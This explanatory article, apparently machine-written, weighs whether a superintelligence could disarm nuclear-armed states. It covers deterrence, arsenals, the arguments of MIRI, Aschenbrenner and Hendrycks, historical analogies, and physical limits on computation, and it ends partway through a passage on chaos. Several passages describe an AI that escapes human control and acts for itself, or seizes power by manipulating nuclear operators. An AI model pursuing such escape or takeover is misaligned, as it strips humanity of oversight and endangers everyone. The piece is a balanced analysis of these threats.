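# Could a superintelligence disarm nuclear powers, or would it be only a limited improvement on top human experts?

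## What is the dispute about, and what does a nuclear deterrent depend on?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some writers expect that such a system, or a state that controlled one, could overpower every rival, including nuclear-armed states. Others agree that it would be formidable but doubt that it could go that far. They point out that to disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must find weapons that have been carefully hidden and destroy or disable nearly all of them at about the same time, without a rehearsal. The dispute involves both AI forecasting and nuclear strategy, two fields whose practitioners have seldom talked to one another.

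### One word and three claims

Superintelligence is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?*). Chess programs have outplayed every human for years but don't qualify, because they can only play chess. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for how states should handle the technology, gives a similar definition, "AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* uses a looser one, under which a system need only exceed human capabilities, by any margin, in every strategically important domain.

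Anyone who predicts that superintelligence will defeat nuclear powers is making at least three claims: that AI will outperform every human expert, that it will do so by an enormous margin, and that this margin will be enough to defeat armed states that resist. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires a large margin, so a system that beat every expert narrowly would not qualify. The definition does not establish whether anyone can build a system that does.

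How far AI could surpass human experts at a task depends on headroom, the gap between the best human performance and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because a careful child can already draw against any opponent. The design of new materials may have a great deal. Even a large advantage in skill does not guarantee success. Someone can believe that AI will far surpass human submarine-hunters and still doubt that it could find every submarine, if too little of the signal survives in seawater. But if an arsenal has an undiscovered flaw, an AI only slightly better than the specialists who maintain it could be enough to defeat it.

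### The two views

The overwhelming-power view holds that a superintelligence could defeat any human opponent, including nuclear-armed states. It starts from the observation that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains. Bostrom (2009) argued this in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, and added that brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, an AI that lifted the limit would speed up every later military invention. Hendrycks and his co-authors reason similarly, suggesting that sole possession of superintelligence might make one nation as superior to its rivals as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. They mention sensors that make the ocean transparent, AI that pinpoints mobile missile launchers, and a missile defence that leaves the enemy no way to strike back. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher,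 expects sensors and swarms of tiny drones to defeat the deterrent. Holders of the view often also assume a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far superhuman within weeks or months, leaving rivals little time to react.

The bounded view is that physical, informational and practical limits would keep the advantage well short of that. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, defended a version of it in a March 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. They expect AI to bring very significant economic and military advantages, but they also expect defenders to respond with countermeasures, meaning anything a defender does to defeat a new way of finding, hitting or blocking its weapons. Many of these are cheap, such as netting over a road, a decoy truck or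 a faster launcher. Edward Geist, a scholar at the research organisation RAND, goes further, arguing that AI may help the side that hides more than the side that seeks, by improving military deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* sets his argument against that of Hendrycks and his co-authors.

Both camps hedge their claims. The Conquistador comparison includes the word "might", and Lalwani concedes that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus". Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether AI could nullify a deterrent. They think the most common mistake in the debate is to underrate what AI may do, and the second most common is to imagine a godlike machine for which no task is too hard.

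The attacker could be a government or an AI that has escaped human control and acts for itself. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the second case as a separate threat to national security. The distinction matters for deterrence because a government has cities and a population to lose, but it is harder to say what an uncontrolled AI would have to lose. It would presumably need data centres and electricity, at least until it had built replacements, but nobody knows whether a threat against those would restrain it.

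### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act by persuading it that the act would probably fail, or would do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after a nuclear attack. The number of warheads a state owns matters less than the number that would survive and could still reach their targets.

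When two states each have this capability against the other, strategists call the situation mutual assured destruction. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) adds that each side must also recognise that both have it. The condition therefore depends partly on belief, and a state may trust a deterrent that a rival has secretly learned to defeat, or panic over one that is sound. The paper quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1960 that the balance is stable only when neither side could, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back.

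A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. The extreme case is a disarming first strike, also called a "splendid first strike", which is meant to leave the victim no usable nuclear weapons. Damage limitation is the more modest aim of reducing the harm an enemy's weapons can do, even if some survive. Planners have long studied counterforce. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, explains that it is attractive because a successful first strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours.

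### The arsenals

Nine states have nuclear weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) give the same totals for the Federation of American Scientists but count 3,912 deployed warheads, which was SIPRI's figure a year earlier.

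The table gives SIPRI's estimates by state. For Russia, the United States and China, it includes only intercontinental launchers, though these states also have shorter-range nuclear weapons.

| State | Stockpile | Deployed warheads | Missile submarines | Land-based missile launchers | Aircraft with a nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 | 324, in silos and on mobile launchers | 60 bombers, plus shorter-range aircraft |
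| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 | 400, all in silos | 65 bombers, plus fighters |
| China | 620 | 34 | 6 | 475, in silos and on mobile launchers | 20 bombers |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 | none | 50 fighters |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 | none | none |
| India | 190 | 12 | 3 | 88 | 48 |
| Pakistan | 170 | none | none | 126 | 36 |
| Israel | 90 | none | 5, possibly with nuclear cruise missiles | 50 | 50 |
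| North Korea | 60 | none | none in service | total unknown | none listed |

Submarines are generally the hardest of these forces to destroy, because they can stay under water for months and seawater stops radar. Britain relies on them alone. It keeps at least one at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads aboard, so on an ordinary day a single vessel may be the part of its deterrent best able to survive a surprise attack. France assigns 240 of its 290 warheads to submarines. An American ballistic missile submarine has 20 missile tubes, and Kristensen and Korda estimate an average of four or five warheads per missile, so an attacker who missed one fully loaded submarine could face 80 to 100 warheads.

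A silo is a hardened underground tube that holds one missile. It cannot move, and analysts can pick it out on satellite images, so its missile survives an attack either because the silo withstands the blast or because the missile has already left. Under a posture called launch on warning, a state fires its missiles when its sensors report an incoming attack, before the attacking missiles arrive. Accurate aim doesn't help the attacker if the silo is empty when the warhead lands. Leaders have little time to decide, because a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. Russia and the United States guard against false alarms by requiring two independent kinds of sensor to agree. China appears to be building a similar system. According to the US Department of Defense, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launch within 90 seconds and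 alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target push states towards launch on warning, because one such missile can threaten as many as ten silos.

Mobile launchers are large trucks that carry missiles from one hiding place to another. Russia and China have them, but the United States does not. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the reason is political, since Americans would not put up with nuclear missiles on their roads.

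Bombers are most exposed on the ground. In Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, destroyed Russian strategic bombers with small drones. Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* quotes one analyst's estimate that a $500 drone could destroy an aircraft worth tens of millions. Kristensen and Korda now report considerable uncertainty about how many Russian bombers are in working order, partly because of the losses in 2025.

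A government can use these weapons only if it can give the order to fire. The systems that warn of attack and carry launch orders are together called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The United States has more than 150 of them, including infrared satellites, ground radars, command posts and radio links. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. A British submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if the national command had been destroyed.

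Readiness differs too. Pakistan stores its warheads apart from its missiles, as Israel probably does, and China and India do the same with most of theirs. A surprise attack on these states would meet few weapons ready to fire, though the attacker would have to locate the storage sites and know how much was in them. Even the totals are uncertain. North Korea has probably assembled around 60 warheads but may have enough material for 90, and an attacker who was unsure which figure was right could not tell whether it had destroyed the last one. (Intelligence services presumably know more than the public estimates reveal. How much more is anyone's guess.)

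Whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power is therefore a separate question for each country. North Korea has a small arsenal and no missile submarine in service. Russia has 13 missile submarines, hundreds of long-range missiles, some of them on trucks, and about 1,800 shorter-range warheads in storage. A method that worked against North Korea might fail completely against Russia.

### Three ways to remove a second strike

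In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani described three ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent. The attacker could destroy the weapons in a disarming first strike, which would require locating all of them, including those on submarines and mobile launchers. It could disable the victim's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) so that the launch order never reaches the weapons. Or it could intercept the missiles after launch.

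An attacker could also combine these methods. Suppose that a state has 1,000 warheads and a first strike destroys 90 per cent of them. If missile defences then stop 90 per cent of the remaining hundred, ten arrive. Together the two measures have removed 99 per cent of the retaliation, though neither would be nearly enough alone, so it is a mistake to judge each method only by whether it could do the whole job. But ten warheads can still wreck ten cities, and the calculation is optimistic for the attacker because it treats 90 per cent as a dependable figure. A new decoy may fool the defences and let most of the hundred through, and the attacker would not know whether the defences worked until the retaliation came.

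### Why the answer matters

As long as nuclear powers can still retaliate after a first strike, there are limits to what even a very large lead in AI can achieve against them. Winter-Levy gives the example of the United States and Russia today. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far superior conventional forces, but it cannot simply impose its will, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. Contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on what he calls the "balance of nerves".

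If AI made second strikes impossible, that restraint would disappear. Writers on AI use the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, defines it in nuclear terms as the ability to incapacitate the arsenals of all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. This is a very demanding standard, since an American government that could disarm China but not Russia would not meet it. Goldstein and Salib think the prospect is dangerous whoever leads the race, because states that feared for their deterrents might give launch authority to more people or build automatic systems like Perimeter. Either step would raise the risk of an accidental nuclear war.

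Even a deterrent that works does not protect everything. Moscow had long maintained that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response, but Ukraine attacked its bombers anyway. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) recounts that in May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and that both sides took steps to avoid escalation. Nuclear threats are credible mainly when a state's territory or the survival of its government is at stake. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect that a country with a commanding lead in AI could win proxy wars, in which nuclear powers back opposite sides without fighting each other, even if every arsenal stayed intact. They argue that if the United States lost the AI race, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but could hardly threaten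 nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

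## Why do some expect superintelligence to overpower any human defence?

Those who expect a superintelligence to overpower any human defence argue that it would do science and engineering so much faster and better than people that it would soon be fighting with the technology of a later century. They do not claim to know how a nuclear-armed state would lose. Bostrom set out much of the reasoning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The bluntest recent versions come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI published *The Problem* (2025), and two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book's sixth chapter, "We'd Lose", is about a fight between people and a superintelligence.

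### From faster thinking to faster weapons

MIRI's argument starts with speed. A transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron can fire. One thought may take a vast number of switchings, so a computer wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, but today's systems already write prose and code far faster than any person. As a minimum, MIRI asks readers to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to work at only 10 to 100 times human speed, or between ten weeks and two years of thinking each week. Neither figure comes from measurement, and the gap between them is large enough to change the rest of the argument.

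Then there are the copies. A country needs more than twenty years to raise and train a scientist, but a company that has trained one AI can copy it. Amodei expects that the computers used for training could run millions of copies, which could work separately or together. He compares the result to a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and each taking ten mental steps for every one that a human takes. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that the copies would not even have to be cleverer than people. AIs of merely human ability could defeat humanity if their numbers and resources came to rival those of human civilisation. (Fifty million copies of one system may share the same blind spots, so they might be worth less than fifty million different scientists.)

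Speed and numbers only give more of the thinking that people already do. Bostrom treats quality as a separate form of superintelligence, in which the system has ideas that no number of ordinary minds would reach. MIRI argues that there must be room for such minds, because evolution has had little time to work on general intelligence and faced constraints that engineers do not. For instance, the human birth canal can widen only so far before it interferes with walking, and this limited the size of the brain. Engineers who want a bigger artificial brain can sometimes add more chips. This is a good reason to doubt that human ability is the upper limit, but it doesn't show how much better than people a system could be at finding submarines.

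A capable AI system could help to design its successor, which could design a better one. The statistician I. J. Good called this loop an "intelligence explosion". Amodei thinks that it has begun. He wrote in January 2026 that AI was producing much of Anthropic's code, and that a generation of AI able to build the next one by itself might be only one or two years away. In Bostrom's scenario, the loop gives the AI what he calls superpowers in fields such as hacking, strategy and technological research. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world, so a system with a rival of similar strength would have none.

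*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), states the military conclusion most clearly. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working on weapons day and night. They would make a century of military progress in less than a decade, as if an army had gone from horses and rifles to tanks in a couple of years, then to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles in a couple more. Robots would then build these weapons in factories that multiplied fast enough for the leading economy to grow by tens of per cent a year. He concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of technology.

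If superintelligence compressed a century of progress into a decade, as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 years of progress at the normal rate. But if the need to test and build things held progress to three times its normal speed, a two-year lead would be worth only six years, and a country six years behind in military technology is seldom helpless. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months could be enough to overpower a rival's defences. He assumes that AI would improve very quickly and that some of its weapons, such as superhuman hacking, would not require new factories.

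MIRI concedes that research would not speed up as much as thought. A car that goes a hundred times faster does not let its owner shop a hundred times faster, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. But MIRI argues that good planners need fewer tests. Software developers try several designs a day because each test takes little effort, while designers of space probes plan carefully and run simulations because every launch is expensive. An AI for which every experiment was slow could plan and simulate all its work in the same way. It could also choose to work with very small machines or engineered microbes, because experiments on them run faster. This argument is plausible for some problems and weaker for others, since a simulation is only as good as its data. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The Problem* objected that the essay relies throughout on a very fast takeoff, and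 that a slower one would support a weaker conclusion.

Speed matters against nuclear powers in particular because they have so far had time to adapt their deterrents. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers what would have happened if the United States had acquired a fully developed intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s. The Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine in service, so Washington would have been sorely tempted to strike. In reality the missile arrived in stages, and each side had years to protect its forces against the other's latest model. If an AI delivered several such advances at once, the victim might have no time to respond. The essay takes superintelligence seriously, but it considers it unlikely that even a large technological lead would let an attacker defeat a deterrent solely by destroying the weapons, partly because decoys and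 camouflage are cheap.

### The weapons it might build

Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence would let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. In his account, better sensors and analysis would locate mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would slip across the border, find the nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He adds that this leaves out completely new kinds of technology, such as a way to switch off every nuclear weapon from a distance.

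Some of these proposals are better supported than others. The sensors and interceptors extend programmes that governments already run, so there are physical limits and budgets to check them against. The drones are more speculative. Aschenbrenner does not estimate how far a machine that small could travel, what would power it, how it would get into a guarded site, or how a billion of them would stay unnoticed until they were used. He gives no mechanism at all for the remote switch. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or everything that could slow things down, but replies that a decisive advantage would not need godlike advances. That may well be right against a conventional army, but he assumes, without showing, that it is also true against a nuclear arsenal.

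*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, distinguishes more carefully between weapons that would give "subnuclear dominance", meaning control over rivals in everything short of nuclear war, and those that would give a "strategic monopoly" by also cancelling the nuclear deterrent. Its examples of the first kind are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and next-generation drones. By this classification, the weapon Aschenbrenner relies on most for sabotage would leave nuclear deterrence intact.

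Hendrycks and colleagues list the transparent ocean, the tracking of mobile launchers and perfect missile defence among the capabilities that could give a state a strategic monopoly. They also include a "fog of war machine" that would generate elaborate deceptions to confuse an enemy about what was happening. Such a machine could help either side. Geist, the RAND scholar who expects AI to favour hiding, would expect it to help the defender, whose launchers are safer when the attacker cannot tell real ones from fakes. The list ends with "unknown unknowns", weapons that nobody can yet foresee. Hendrycks and colleagues attach no probabilities or costs to these possibilities. Their main argument does not require them, because it is that states would sabotage a rival's AI project out of fear that one of these weapons might work.

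Amodei thinks the country of AI geniuses he describes would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if it chose to. He is more tentative about nuclear deterrence, writing only that he is "not totally sure" anyone can rely on it. He suggests that powerful AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that watch for launches. It might also let a government take over other countries through surveillance and propaganda, without any single moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. He allows that none of this may be feasible and that the deterrent may hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on that. In a footnote, he urges nuclear-armed democracies to make their forces more secure and warns that nobody knows which defences would work against a powerful AI.

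Amodei and Aschenbrenner make different claims, although writers often cite them together. Aschenbrenner predicts that the nuclear deterrent will probably fail against a superintelligence, while Amodei thinks that it might, and that this is reason enough to worry. A reader who put the chance of failure at one in ten could still agree with Amodei.

### Inventions that nobody can list

The most general argument for overwhelming power, which doesn't depend on any of these weapons, is that people cannot list what a better mind would invent, since anyone who could list the inventions would already have made them. On this view, listing obstacles to known methods proves little. MIRI claims that people could anticipate a hundred new lines of attack from a superintelligence "and still not have scratched the surface". AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* compares the situation to playing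 chess against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. An ordinary player cannot predict Carlsen's moves but can predict that he will win.

History gives the argument some support. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine". Hendrycks and colleagues recount that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched the nuclear chain reaction. Twelve years later the United States had the atomic bomb. An analyst who in 1932 had listed every known way to destroy a city with one aircraft would have missed it. But turning Szilard's idea into a weapon took years of work, and the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, consumed 0.4 per cent of American GDP. The effort could succeed only because a chain reaction is physically possible. Many devices that inventors wanted just as badly, such as perpetual-motion machines,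 are physically impossible.

Critics reply that nobody can say what an undescribed invention would cost, how long it would take to build, or how an opponent could counter it. And if "a better mind would find a way" were enough to show that a superintelligence could disarm Russia, it would be enough to show that a superintelligence could do anything, including things it actually couldn't do. The same argument can be made for the defence, because a state with its own advanced AI might find unforeseeable ways to hide its missiles.

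In the chess comparison, spectators can bet on Carlsen because they have seen thousands of games between strong and weak players and know that the rules allow skill to decide the result. But in some positions skill makes no difference. If each side has only its king left, even the best player in history cannot beat a beginner. The dispute over nuclear weapons is partly about whether a well-maintained second-strike force creates a similar situation, and nobody can settle that just by pointing out how capable a superintelligence would be.

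Each side thinks the other should carry the burden of proof. MIRI notes that soon after AI could do a task at all, it has repeatedly gone from worse than the best humans to far better. MIRI argues that it would be "incredibly strange" if this pattern broke down for science and engineering, so sceptics should explain why it would. It also argues that not knowing the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely, just as a lottery ticket isn't equally likely to win or lose. MIRI believes that bad outcomes for humanity are more likely. An attacker able to prepare many plans at once would need only one to succeed.

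Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* calls the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and says the book offers "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. A milder review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open, including whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. Amodei shares many of Yudkowsky and Soares's fears but also distrusts long arguments from first principles. His warning that "clean-sounding stories" often turn out wrong was about predictions that AI will seek power, but it applies equally to predictions about what AI could do with that power.

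A small chance that an unknown weapon is coming can be reason enough for a government to protect its submarines better. Predicting that nuclear powers will lose requires much stronger evidence, because the argument from unforeseeable inventions shows only that a list of failed methods is incomplete, not that any method missing from it would work. MIRI remarks that one success is enough, but failures also matter when the victim has nuclear weapons, because a failed attempt that the victim notices may provoke the retaliation it was meant to prevent.

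### Cortés, the Gulf War and the American monopoly

Nobody has seen a superintelligence fight, so people who expect it to win often argue by analogy to wars between unequal sides. MIRI says it would win for the same reason that a modern army would defeat an eleventh-century one. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Spanish conquest of Mexico, which seems like a better example because it happened.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and 16 horses, and by August 1521 the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. The Spaniards had steel swords and armour, crossbows, cannon and some early firearms, while the Aztecs fought mainly with stone-edged weapons and wore padded cotton. But the Spaniards had the same kinds of weapons in June 1520, when the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed several hundred of them in one night. Before the Spaniards returned, smallpox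 swept through the local population, which had no immunity, and killed Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had led the resistance. Cortés also came back with tens of thousands of local allies, especially from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege, which lasted more than two months.

Weapons mattered a great deal, especially the small warships Cortés had built to control the lake around the city, which the Aztecs could not match. But superior technology alone had already failed once. Proponents of the overwhelming-power view can fairly answer that recruiting allies is a use of intelligence, and that a superintelligence might be much better at it than Cortés. The conquest then depended on politics as well as invention, and on an epidemic that no one planned. The comparison also leaves out the most important consideration here, the ability to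 retaliate, since the Aztecs had no way to destroy Seville.

Aschenbrenner gives a more recent example, the 1991 Gulf War. By his account, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and was well dug in, but the coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. He counts 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis, and 31 coalition tanks lost against more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes this to the coalition's guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, and better sensors and tank sights.

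The coalition had other advantages besides technology. The United States alone sent more than half a million troops, and post-war estimates of the Iraqi force were well below what the coalition had expected to meet, although Aschenbrenner writes that the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers. Before the ground attack began, coalition aircraft had bombed Iraqi positions for more than five weeks, and many Iraqi soldiers had deserted. The American army was a volunteer force that had spent years preparing to fight the Soviet Union, while much of the Iraqi front line consisted of conscripts. Better tank sights help more when the crew knows how to use them and the opposing crew has not posted sentries or dug its tank in properly. Nobody can say exactly how much of the result came from equipment and how much from training, so the war cannot show what a 20-year technological lead would achieve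 by itself.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. The coalition spent months assembling its army in Saudi Arabia, within reach of Iraqi missiles, which would have been a far greater gamble against a nuclear power. The war therefore does not test the point Winter-Levy made to 80,000 Hours, that a deterrent restrains even much stronger states. The standard of success would also be stricter against a nuclear power, because the coalition could lose 31 tanks and still triumph, whereas 31 nuclear warheads hitting American cities would have been the worst disaster in the country's history. Aschenbrenner's other example has the same problem. Iran attacked Israel in 2024 with about 300 drones and missiles, and the defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of them. If all of them had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 per cent would have caused three nuclear explosions.

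MIRI's analogy of an eleventh-century army facing a modern one also has this weakness. The older army's swords would be useless, but an old nuclear warhead still destroys a city unless newer technology stops it from arriving.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to disarm or subdue the Soviet Union. It had few bombs in the early years, and the Soviet army was strong in Europe, but reluctance also played a part. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, but no American president ordered them. Bostrom's answer to this precedent, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports it, is that many of the things that stop people from exploiting a decisive strategic advantage would not stop an AI acting for itself. For example, people hesitate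 to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

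## What limits do physics and mathematics place on prediction and calculation?

Some limits apply to every inventor, including a superintelligence, even though nobody can list what it would invent. Each step of a calculation takes energy and time. Small errors in a measurement can grow until a forecast based on it is useless. The available data may not contain the answer. These limits are separate, since a faster computer doesn't make a thermometer more accurate, and neither a faster computer nor a better thermometer can reveal somebody's password.

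### The physical limit on computing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM worked out the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit, the smallest unit of data. This minimum is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to Physics Today's *Nanoscale magnet tests the Landauer limit* (2016). Jeffrey Bokor's team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the theory by flipping tiny magnets that resemble real computer storage. Each flip took about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Zeptojoule Nanomagnetic Switch Supports Fundamental Limit of Computing*. That is twice the minimum but consistent with it, given the experiment's uncertainty.

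Working computers use far more energy than this bound requires. Notes from the University of Cambridge estimate that mainstream chips of 2016 to 2018 used about a million times the minimum. If efficiency doubled every 18 months, engineers would need some 30 years to close this gap. A "reversible" computer could in principle use even less than the minimum, because the bound applies only to erasing information and such a computer would keep its intermediate results. Landauer's bound therefore gives no reason to think that machine intelligence must stop near the human level.

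The bound does rule out some kinds of brute force. Even if an ordinary computer worked at Landauer's minimum and erased only one bit per guess, trying every 256-bit encryption key would take more energy than the Sun gives out in 10²² years. A code-breaker would do better to look for a flaw in the software or steal the key.

### How quickly the work grows

How much a millionfold improvement in computers would help depends on how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. Computer scientists call the study of this growth computational complexity. For example, physicists have known the equation that governs electrons in a solid, Schrödinger's, for a century. But every electron repels every other, so an exact calculation must deal with all of them together. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the repeating unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. Recording their joint state on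 a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction of space, takes 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Each further electron multiplies the total by 1,000, so a computer a million times better could handle only two more electrons.

Physicists use approximations instead. They often want to calculate a material's band gap, the range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED and affects how a transistor works. A faster method, the local density approximation (LDA), works with the overall density of the electrons and treats them as if they formed a uniform gas. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. A more accurate method, GW, takes better account of how the electrons affect one another, but in its standard form the computing time grows with the fourth power. The table shows what this means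 if a 128-core computer needs one minute for 100 electrons with LDA and 100 minutes with GW.

| Electrons | LDA | Standard GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Even calculations that take that long don't give exact answers. LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. In a 2006 comparison, even a thorough version of GW gave band gaps for diamond, calcium oxide and zinc oxide that differed from the measured values by 7 to 11 per cent. Sceptics conclude that a superintelligence could know all the relevant physics and still be unable to calculate a simple property of an unfamiliar material to within 1 per cent.

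The running times in this example are now badly out of date. *StochasticGW-GPU* (Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of GW that samples random combinations of electron states, so the amount of computation grows almost in proportion to the number of electrons. After a separate preliminary calculation, computing one energy level took about 13 minutes for a silicon cluster with 1,344 electrons and about 45 minutes for one with 35,144. At the rates in the table, standard GW would have needed around three million years for the larger cluster. Thomas and colleagues used a much bigger computer, with 1,024 graphics processors, but the extra hardware explains only a small part of the difference.

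Other groups have reduced the computation without random sampling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Low-scaling GW calculations of quasi-particle energies for extended systems*, cut the scaling of the slowest steps from the fourth power of system size to the square or better, which already saves computation for systems of fewer than 100 atoms. *Efficient GW band structure calculations using Gaussian basis functions* (2025) reports a full calculation for a single-layer semiconductor in about 24 hours on a laptop with an unusually large 192 gigabytes of memory.

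Accuracy has improved less. The random sampling that Thomas and colleagues use adds an error of up to 0.03 electronvolts to each energy level, about 2 per cent of the 1.36-electronvolt gap they found for the largest cluster. More samples would shrink this error but would not remove the errors of GW itself.

Machine learning has done more to improve the accuracy of the methods that need less computation. Density functional theory, the family that includes LDA, would be exact if anyone knew the right formula for one part of the electrons' energy, the exchange-correlation functional. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, trained a neural network called Skala on about 400,000 highly accurate energy differences to estimate this functional. On a standard collection of 55 chemistry tests, Skala's latest version has an overall error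 of 2.8 kilocalories per mole, compared with 3.2 for the best of the more computationally demanding functionals in their comparison. Chemists usually want errors below about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which Skala achieves for one group of small molecules but not across the whole collection.

These tests mostly cover molecules made of common elements, and an accurate reaction energy doesn't guarantee an accurate band gap for a crystal. *Native implementation of the machine-learned Skala exchange-correlation functional in CP2K* (2026) adapts Skala for solids and liquids. *Molecular Implementation of the Machine-Learned Skala Exchange-Correlation Functional in CP2K through GauXC* (2026) still describes the functional as the main uncontrolled approximation in practical simulations.

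Human researchers cut a two-year calculation to less than an hour. The two years reflected the speed of one algorithm, and sceptics were wrong to treat it as a limit on the problem itself. But nobody has shown that a fast and accurate method exists for every material, and where none exists, even a superintelligence could not find one. Quantum computers speed up only certain kinds of calculation, which may include some of these.

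### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) ask what would be impossible even for a mind with unlimited thinking power that had to obey the laws of physics. Their main example is the long-range prediction of chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the entire future because it knew every force and the position of every object. Chaos would prevent any real intelligence from doing this, because it could not measure the starting positions perfectly.

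The mathematics is short. Suppose that a measurement is wrong by a small amount d and that the error grows at a rate L. After a time t, the error is d × e^(Lt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches D, the largest that its user can tolerate. Setting d × e^(LT) equal to D and solving for T gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/L) ln(D/d)

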